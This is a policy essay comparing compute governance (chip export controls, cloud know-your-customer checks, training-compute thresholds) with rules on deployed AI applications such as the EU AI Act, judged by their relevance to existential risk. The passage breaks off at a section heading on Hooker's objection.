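# Compute Governance for Existential Risk, Compared with the Governance of Deployed AI Applications

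## What do compute governance and application governance each act on?

"Compute" means the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, along with the specialised chips that supply it. Compute governance is policy that monitors, steers or limits AI development early in the supply chain, by acting on those chips, the data centres that hold them or the amount of computation a developer performs. Application governance applies later, setting rules for AI systems in use, such as a hiring tool or a medical device, and for the companies that supply and operate them.

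The choice between compute governance and application governance matters most to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Many safety researchers think compute governance would help prevent this, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) go further in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that rules on deployed AI cannot protect against the most severe risks unless governments also regulate development. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact understanding of what each kind of rule acts on.

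### From the chip to the affected person

Compute governance acts on the supply chain that produces AI chips and provides computing power to developers. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip, and a manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates it with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. After testing, the chips are installed by the thousand in data centres. A few AI developers own their data centres, but most rent computing time from cloud companies, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the largest outside China when Sastry and colleagues described the chain. A government can, for example, require a licence to export chips, or require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large computing jobs.

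The next stage is the training run. Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers. Post-training then refines the model with less computation and a good deal of human labour. The finished model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and a fairly small amount of compute can run it. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and so permanently lose control of those models.

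Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while chip speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It required American developers to notify the government of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it required owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the notification threshold. Real clusters run below their top speed and would take longer.

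Inference is the running of a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but people ask for so many answers that inference accounts for most AI computing overall. Most people can use a model such as GPT-5 only once it has been built into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. The developer can offer such a system as a hosted service, or let other firms connect their own software to the model, so a shop's customer-service chatbot may well run on a model that the shop has no copy of.

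The European Commission's *Article 3* text gives the EU AI Act's names for these parties. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. The person affected, such as a job applicant, has often neither bought nor chosen the system. Application governance acts at the stage where a provider sells the product and a deployer uses it on someone.

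Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively inside the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the experimental stage and doing real work, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. The governance primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the prediction that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Some of that use consists of helping to build the next model, which need not involve any customer. Rules that take effect when a product reaches the market can miss internal use entirely. Compute governance could still apply, because internal use occupies data-centre chips just as public use does.

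### The harms in view

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition depends on how bad the outcome would be, whatever its cause.

One route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "no clear path to regaining control" in its definition, so a model that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not qualify. Another route is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. Most misuse, such as fraud, does not threaten human extinction. The routes can also overlap, since people might lose control of AI because someone chose to release a highly autonomous system.

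Lawmakers have set very different thresholds for serious harm. Under the EU's AI Act, one person's death or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a "serious incident". California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed "critical harms", which *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises as certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Extinction would far exceed both thresholds, and nobody would be left to bring a claim.

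### Target, trigger and purpose

Any rule has a target, which is what it controls; a trigger, which is what brings someone under it; and a purpose, which is the harm it should prevent. For example, a special speed limit for heavy lorries has speed as its target, a weight above some figure as its trigger, and fewer road deaths as its purpose. People tend to describe an AI rule by whichever of these parts they noticed first, and then misunderstand each other.

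Since 19 November 2026, a US company has needed a licence to ship a large batch of AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company and the exporter files certain reports. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. The rule acts on the movement of chips. The class of chip and the country of destination together trigger the licence requirement, regardless of whether the chips will one day power a translation app or a recruitment tool. The purpose is national security, because the Bureau thinks chips may leak from Malaysia to countries of concern, where they could support weapons development or cyber-espionage.

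The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs among the high-risk uses of AI. According to the Commission's *Article 26* text, an employer in Germany that uses such software must assign human oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. These duties govern the employer's conduct and are triggered by the use of AI in recruitment. The Commission explains their purpose by pointing out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The duties are the same whether the software contains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, or a small program trained on an office computer. After an amendment in 2026, the rules for this group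 of high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

Both rules could apply to the same software, years apart, without the officials on either side needing each other's information. A licensing officer in Washington has no reason to learn which employer screened which applicants, nor does an inspector checking on the German employer need to know how many chips trained the model.

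Real rules don't separate the two approaches quite this neatly. The US chip rule also controls end use. An exporter needs a licence if it learns that a data centre, wherever it is, will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed, added up across a data centre or several linked ones. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. So the officials who control chips do consider use, but only in broad categories. Under the European rules, an employer who identifies a serious incident must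 immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, which sends information back up the chain after the harm has occurred.

Purpose is the easiest of the three to get wrong. The dangers that the Bureau lists for the US rule are military and intelligence ones. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order prescribes it as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". A similar licence could perhaps be used to hold back a training run that threatened everyone, including the exporting country. But today's export controls, though they act on the same target, have a different purpose, so it is a mistake to cite them as existential-risk policy.

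### Between the chip and the product

Rules on developers and models fall in the middle of the chain. They often use a compute threshold to determine who is covered, without regulating compute itself. For example, Executive Order 14110 required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the model and share the results of safety tests.

Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that a count of training compute can bring a model under rules that make no use of hardware, whereas compute governance depends on what the hardware can do. The two are easily confused. AISafety.info defines compute governance as control over access to hardware, but its list of measures in force in 2024 includes a duty to report large training runs, which does not deny anyone access.

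Ball and Ramakrishnan sort the possible rules largely by what triggers them. Use-based regulation is triggered by the use of AI for some kind of decision. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in decisions about matters such as insurance and employment. Model-based regulation is triggered by a property of the model, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047. They prefer entity-based regulation, which would apply to a company once it spent, say, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that some dangers come from neither a model nor its use. For example, a developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own, and no rule about the properties of the developer's models would cover that lapse. What triggers a rule can also differ from what the rule regulates. A company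 that crossed the spending threshold might face duties about its models, its security or the vetting of its staff.

One statute can combine several of these kinds of governance. According to the European Parliament timeline, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so "the European approach" covers more than application governance.

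"Upstream" and "downstream" also need care, because they describe positions in the chain only relative to each other. Sastry and colleagues use "upstream" for control over the inputs to AI development, especially chips. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment upstream of external deployment, because the systems a company uses in-house shape the ones it later sells. In the AI Act, a "downstream provider" is a firm that builds a model into a system. The maker of a CV-screening tool is therefore downstream of the model's developer and, in the ordinary sense, upstream of the employer that uses the tool. A rule on releasing a model is upstream of every application that uses the model and downstream of the chips that trained it.

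Export control can apply to AI models as well as to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of certain AI models, alongside its licensing system for chips, so the same agency had rules for both under the same licensing power. The government never enforced the rule, and the regulation of November 2026 deleted the category, Morrison Foerster notes.

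## How can control over chips constrain AI development?

Training a frontier model takes many chips, so a government that controls the chips has some control over who can train one. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing roughly 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They kept buying because a model's error falls smoothly and fairly predictably as its developer adds compute, data and weights.

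Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, and a shortage of any of these could hold a project back. The argument for acting on chips is that a government can find, count and withhold them much more easily than the other inputs.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons, which they call detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

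Chips are detectable because frontier AI needs so many of them in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting the cooling, and sites have grown well beyond that. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI equipment, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That study, from the AI computing research group Epoch AI, used public sources and satellite images, which showed where data centres had replaced villages. Outsiders can therefore estimate the size of a rival's computing site without visiting it. But they can't see what work the chips are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. A determined government could also build underground at extra cost.

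Chips are excludable, meaning that their owner can stop other people from using them, if necessary by pulling out the network cable. A chip also has limited capacity, so one user's work displaces another's. Ideas and data are different, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The owner of a computing cluster can cut off a hacker after noticing the break-in, but can't take back a stolen algorithm.

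Chips are also easy to quantify. An inspector can count them and measure their speed, their memory and how fast they exchange data with each other. A research team's talent has no comparable measure, and citation counts are a poor guide to it. Civil liberties also rightly limit what governments may do to control researchers.

Lastly, very few companies can make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on all four properties:

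| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast between the top and bottom rows seems right. A trained model scores high on concentration because few organisations can produce one. If its developer publishes the weights, regulators lose that advantage and copies become hard to detect and count, so control over chips is strongest before training finishes.

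The situation in the top row could also get worse. Developers may learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites, which would make it harder to detect. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also keep reducing the cost of any given capability, so unregulated chips can do more each year.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

A government can act at any stage of chip production that has few suppliers. The stage with the fewest is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without them, but much less efficiently. In fabrication, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest.

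Designers of AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers stack memory chips and package them beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have been the main suppliers of this memory. Regulators can limit memory as well as raw processor speed, and US rules now set ceilings on both. Packaging is another control point, because a processor without its memory isn't a finished AI chip.

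Chip design looked like a near-monopoly when Sastry and colleagues wrote, because Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. That figure overstates Nvidia's position today, since Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own data centres. But the United States still has a very large lead over China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, based on the number of chips each company makes multiplied by the performance of each chip.

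New chip factories take years to build, so a buyer who loses access to the leading suppliers can't quickly find others. For the same reason, a government that limited chip production for safety couldn't quickly raise it again if it changed its mind.

### Seeing, allocating and withdrawing compute

Sastry and colleagues group the possible policies by whether they help a government learn who is developing advanced AI (visibility), influence who gets the means to develop it (allocation), or respond when someone breaks the rules (enforcement).

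Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters, which gave the government some visibility into who had them. A chip registry would go further by tracking individual chips. The manufacturer would give each AI chip a unique identifier, and every seller would report each transfer to a common ledger. Auditors could then compare the ledger with the chips in data centers and hold the last registered owner responsible for any missing chips. The scheme is plausible because a secret factory could hardly make unregistered chips near the state of the art. How to mark a chip cheaply and permanently is still an open question, and the ledger would be a tempting target for spies.

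A registry shows who holds the chips, but most AI developers rent them from cloud companies. These companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already record how much computing each customer does. They may also be able to distinguish training from inference without reading customers' data, because a cluster that serves a chatbot exchanges traffic with the internet all day, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on the premises. A government could therefore require cloud companies to report very large training jobs, much as it requires banks to report large cash payments.

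The term "know your customer", or KYC, also comes from banking and refers to checks on who a client really is. These checks are hard to do well in cloud computing. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a customer can evade them by splitting a training run among several data centres, renting through an anonymous shell company, or using a virtual private network to disguise its location. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so. Tan suggests concentrating the strictest checks on companies already under restrictions and on customers whose use exceeds a set amount. That seems sensible, since a frontier training run uses far more computing power than an ordinary customer does, but it wouldn't catch a customer who splits the work to stay below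 the set amount.

The terms on which American companies may sell AI chips to China are an example of an allocation policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the limits are a total processing performance of 21,000 (the export rules' measure of chip speed) and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

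Under the conditions of sale printed in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Production for China may not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The buyer must also run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Terms like these let a government set a rough ratio between the computing power of two countries, at least for one product.

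Sastry and colleagues describe a much bolder kind of allocation, a "compute reserve". One government or a group of them would buy most of the advanced chips at market price, then sell or lease them at a pace they choose. For example, they might review the state of AI safety every six months and release only half of the chips on order. The reserve would slow AI development but not reverse it, because developers would keep the chips they already had and go on improving their algorithms. Nobody has set up such a reserve, which would be expensive and would give its managers enormous power.

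Withdrawing access to chips is easiest when the developer rents them. If regulators trace harmful outputs to a particular model, they can ask the cloud company to shut it down and identify the customer. This can happen within hours, while a fine may take years. But it works only while the model stays with that company, and someone with a copy of the weights can move to another company or country. If a developer owns its chips, no cloud company can cut it off, so a government would have to send people to seize the chips or rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip to report or limit its use.

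### Are chips like uranium or chemical precursors?

Supporters of compute governance often compare chips with enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment is the difficult step, and it requires specialised industrial equipment that few suppliers can provide. Similarly, silicon is common, but few companies can make advanced processors from it. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count. Sastry and colleagues quote an objection from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that inspectors can count nuclear weapons, whereas AI is digital, but this applies to AI models and not to the chips they run on.

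A deeper problem with comparing chips to uranium is that a model does not contain the chips that trained it. A government that takes a bomb's uranium has taken the bomb, but seizing a developer's training cluster the day after a run ends would leave the weights intact, and a small fraction of the cluster would be enough to run a copy. A uranium bomb also needs kilograms of material however well it is designed, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a limit that stops a dangerous project this year might not stop it in three years.

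Chemical precursors are closer to chips in that most of their uses are harmless. Thiodiglycol goes into ballpoint-pen ink but can also be made into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such substances, but member states must declare where companies produce or use them in large quantities, and inspectors may visit. A similar system could suit AI chips. But making ink uses up the thiodiglycol, whereas a chip used to forecast the weather can later train an AI model. A one-off check at the time of sale therefore gives much less assurance for chips than for chemicals.

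### US export controls and the rental gap

The main real-world example of compute governance is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. It began on 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced processors and chipmaking equipment. BIS expanded the controls a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about that requirement until BIS confirmed it in May 2026, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

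For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one. Export law deals with goods that move, and a rented chip stays in place while the customer uses it over the internet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that BIS did not consider providing cloud computing subject to the export rules. Tan adds that BIS could have attached conditions about remote use to its chip licences but had not done so.

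Chinese companies used the gap to gain legal access to large numbers of Nvidia chips. Tan, writing in May 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

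Tan also sets out three arguments for leaving the gap open. American intelligence agencies can learn something about Chinese AI from what Chinese firms do on American clouds. Threatening to cut off rental may give Washington more leverage in negotiations than doing it, since it can do it only once. And foreign data centres that find American rules too burdensome might turn to Chinese chips. But supporters of controls thought it made no sense to forbid selling a chip while allowing anyone to rent it.

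BIS closed much of the gap with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) said it aimed to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for the chips that a data centre would rent out, but does not regulate the rental directly.

The requirement applies when a data centre, wherever it is, would supply significant compute to Chinese or other restricted companies. It covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. A seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. Sellers and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will review applications case by case.

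The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip at the January ceiling for sales to China has a performance of 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. Blackwell chips exceed that ceiling, so INF Tech's 2,300 total more than four times the threshold and Tencent's 15,000 more than twenty-six times.

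Yet the threshold is low compared with the needs of frontier training. For 16-bit arithmetic, it amounts to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a cluster of that size running at full capacity would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Tan makes a similar point about INF Tech, which had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. So the rule covers much computing unrelated to building frontier models.

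The rule also requires a licence if a data centre starts serving restricted customers after it has received its chips, even if its owner or operator had no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That could be disruptive in Southeast Asia, where Tan found Chinese customers reserving capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

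Chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil require a separate licence, whoever the data centre's customers are, though American companies are exempt. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

The rule also tightens control over factories. US rules presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the company manufacturing or packaging it can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for chips designed by firms in countries where AI chip exports require a licence, which makes it harder for a Chinese firm to have its designs manufactured abroad.

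Renting from data centres inside the United States seems to remain possible. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, and as Tan explains, a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026, would let BIS control remote access. A brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports giving BIS that authority but warns that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

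### How far behind is China?

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the constraint. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls. Somala and Bye expect the controls to keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia by 2030.

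The controls have very probably denied Chinese developers a lot of computing power. The satellite images and the estimated twenty-five-fold difference in total output both support this. However, a comparison of two sites doesn't show how much compute each country has, and it leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls also don't explain the whole gap, since Nvidia was well ahead before they began.

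They have probably also given Chinese chipmakers more customers. The Chinese government has pressed technology companies to use domestic chips, and Tan describes its response to the offer of H200s as lukewarm. Huawei is trying to compensate for weaker chips by joining up to 15,488 of them in a cluster. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand at home is so strong that the company has put off selling its AI chips around the world. For now, at least, this delay weakens the argument that foreign data centres will switch to Chinese suppliers. In the long run, it may matter more that Huawei has a guaranteed market in which to improve.

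### What about the developers who are allowed to buy?

All these rules restrict a rival state and the companies based there. This is a problem for someone worried about human extinction, because a catastrophe could equally well start with a developer that is legally entitled to its chips. The controls are meant to keep the countries that lead in AI ahead.

BIS wrote in the November rule that an adversary might use advanced AI to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. Keeping compute from such an adversary could reduce that risk. Doing so doesn't reduce the risk that an American company loses control of its own model, and some of the rules protect American companies' supply of chips. Under the January conditions, making chips for China must not use up factory capacity needed for American customers. Under the November rule, an American company can avoid the licence requirement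 in Malaysia through its exporter's reports, without showing that anything it trains there is safe.

The American controls, which began in 2022, have not slowed the overall growth of computing either. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since then, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The controls have influenced who gets the chips far more than how many there are.

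The controls might still help indirectly. If fewer countries can build frontier models, fewer governments have to agree on any future limits. Sastry and colleagues note that spreading computing capacity among many states could make such agreements harder. A secure lead might also give American developers time to be careful. But the export rules don't require them to use the time that way, and a company that fears its American competitors won't be much reassured that a Chinese one is short of chips.

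However, the controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that American rules cannot reach. If Washington and Beijing ever wanted to limit dangerous training runs together, they would have to govern two supply chains instead of one. Secrecy could make matters worse. Sastry and colleagues suggest that hidden computing projects could have the same effect as the Cold War "missile gap," when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for a larger American arsenal.

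The United States has also treated the controls as negotiable. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to the affiliates of companies on its blacklists, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. The two governments then agreed to a truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. This may be reasonable trade diplomacy, but a government that believed the rule was needed to prevent human extinction would presumably not suspend it in exchange for access to rare earths.

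Much of the export-control system could also be used to constrain dangerous AI development at home. Officials now have a legal definition of an advanced AI chip and a way to add up the computing power of linked data centres, and exporters must find out who their customers' customers are. But officials lack authority over domestic developers who are allowed to have the chips. The Export Control Reform Act, on which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a company that bought its chips in California and trained a dangerous model on them in Texas would not need a BIS licence at any stage.

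## How well does training compute identify dangerous models?

A government that wants to oversee developers who lawfully own their chips has to decide which of them to examine, because most AI models pose no existential risk and officials could never test them all. The EU, California and, for a while, the US federal government have therefore selected models by training compute. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP, called the training-compute threshold, must follow additional rules.

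A model's danger depends on its capabilities, and training compute is only a proxy for them. Lawmakers use it mainly because they can get the figure early and cheaply.

### Counting operations

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed during training. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an input and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

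Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure in its database. Developers choose N and D before training starts, so they know roughly what C will be months before the model exists. A law can therefore require them to give notice, or to guard the weights against theft, while the model is still training.

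An inspector can check how much compute a training run used by looking at the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at top speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, Llama's training run would have needed 200,000 such chips for a week. An inspector could confirm the number of chips and their running time from a cloud company's billing records.

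Heim and Koessler mention two other advantages of compute. It is hard to fake, because a developer who cuts it while using the same methods gets a worse model, whereas a developer can often adjust a score on a particular test. Using more compute also costs more money. At the rental prices they assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

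Outsiders who lack the developer's numbers estimate training compute much less accurately. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, it inferred 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A regulator therefore can't reliably work out training compute from the finished model and needs the number from the developer or its cloud company.

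### Where the thresholds are

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They then class it as a model with systemic risk. This category is much broader than existential risk because it covers large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and allows the developer to contest the presumption in the same notice by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of the training data and the number of users. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since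 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, used the same threshold, plus a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

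When President Biden signed the order in 2023, no known model had reached 10²⁶. The government wanted to hear about the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody could predict. The EU's threshold was about level with the best models of the time, since Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵. This roughly explains where the numbers came from, but Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that neither the US nor the EU justified choosing its number over a larger or smaller one. Both thresholds are powers of ten, and nobody had shown that models change in any particular way at either one.

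### How many models exceed them?

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with wide ranges for both. These forecasts count only publicly known models, so they omit models that companies keep for internal use, which would also add to the regulator's workload.

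The totals climb quickly because the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the thresholds have not changed. Grok-3 used 46 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023 only a handful of frontier models exceeded that threshold, but now many models far behind the frontier do, as well as some that nobody had in mind when it was set. Epoch AI thinks the video generators Sora and Veo 2 probably exceed it, and Kumar and Manning say it is unclear whether such models count as general-purpose under the Act.

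The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and in September the 10²⁵ threshold was still in force.

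Heim and Koessler give reasons why regulators might raise or lower the training compute threshold. Regulators might raise it if experience shows that models of a certain size are harmless, or if too many small companies exceed it. They might lower it if better methods let developers build more capable models with less compute.

I think the arrival of larger models is a poor reason for someone worried about extinction to support raising the compute threshold, because a model that can help design a pandemic pathogen doesn't become safer when larger ones appear.

 

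Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed top share of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures. Kumar and Manning tested a similar threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is a manageable number. This threshold suits a regulator looking for abilities that no model has had before. But because it rises with the largest training run, within a few years it would no longer cover new models at a given level of ability, just as many more people became able to build them.

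### A first filter

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an indirect indicator of risk, not a direct measure of it. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, so the connection between compute and risk is looser still. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

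They conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but should generally use testing, not compute, to determine what safeguards a model needs. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny. America's Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it starts a full risk assessment, and the EU requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

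*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if crossing a compute threshold only means registering with the government, a mistake just leaves some company with unnecessary paperwork. A ban on releasing certain models would need a much better trigger.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold doesn't get the closer look. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if somebody notices them.

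### Hooker's objection

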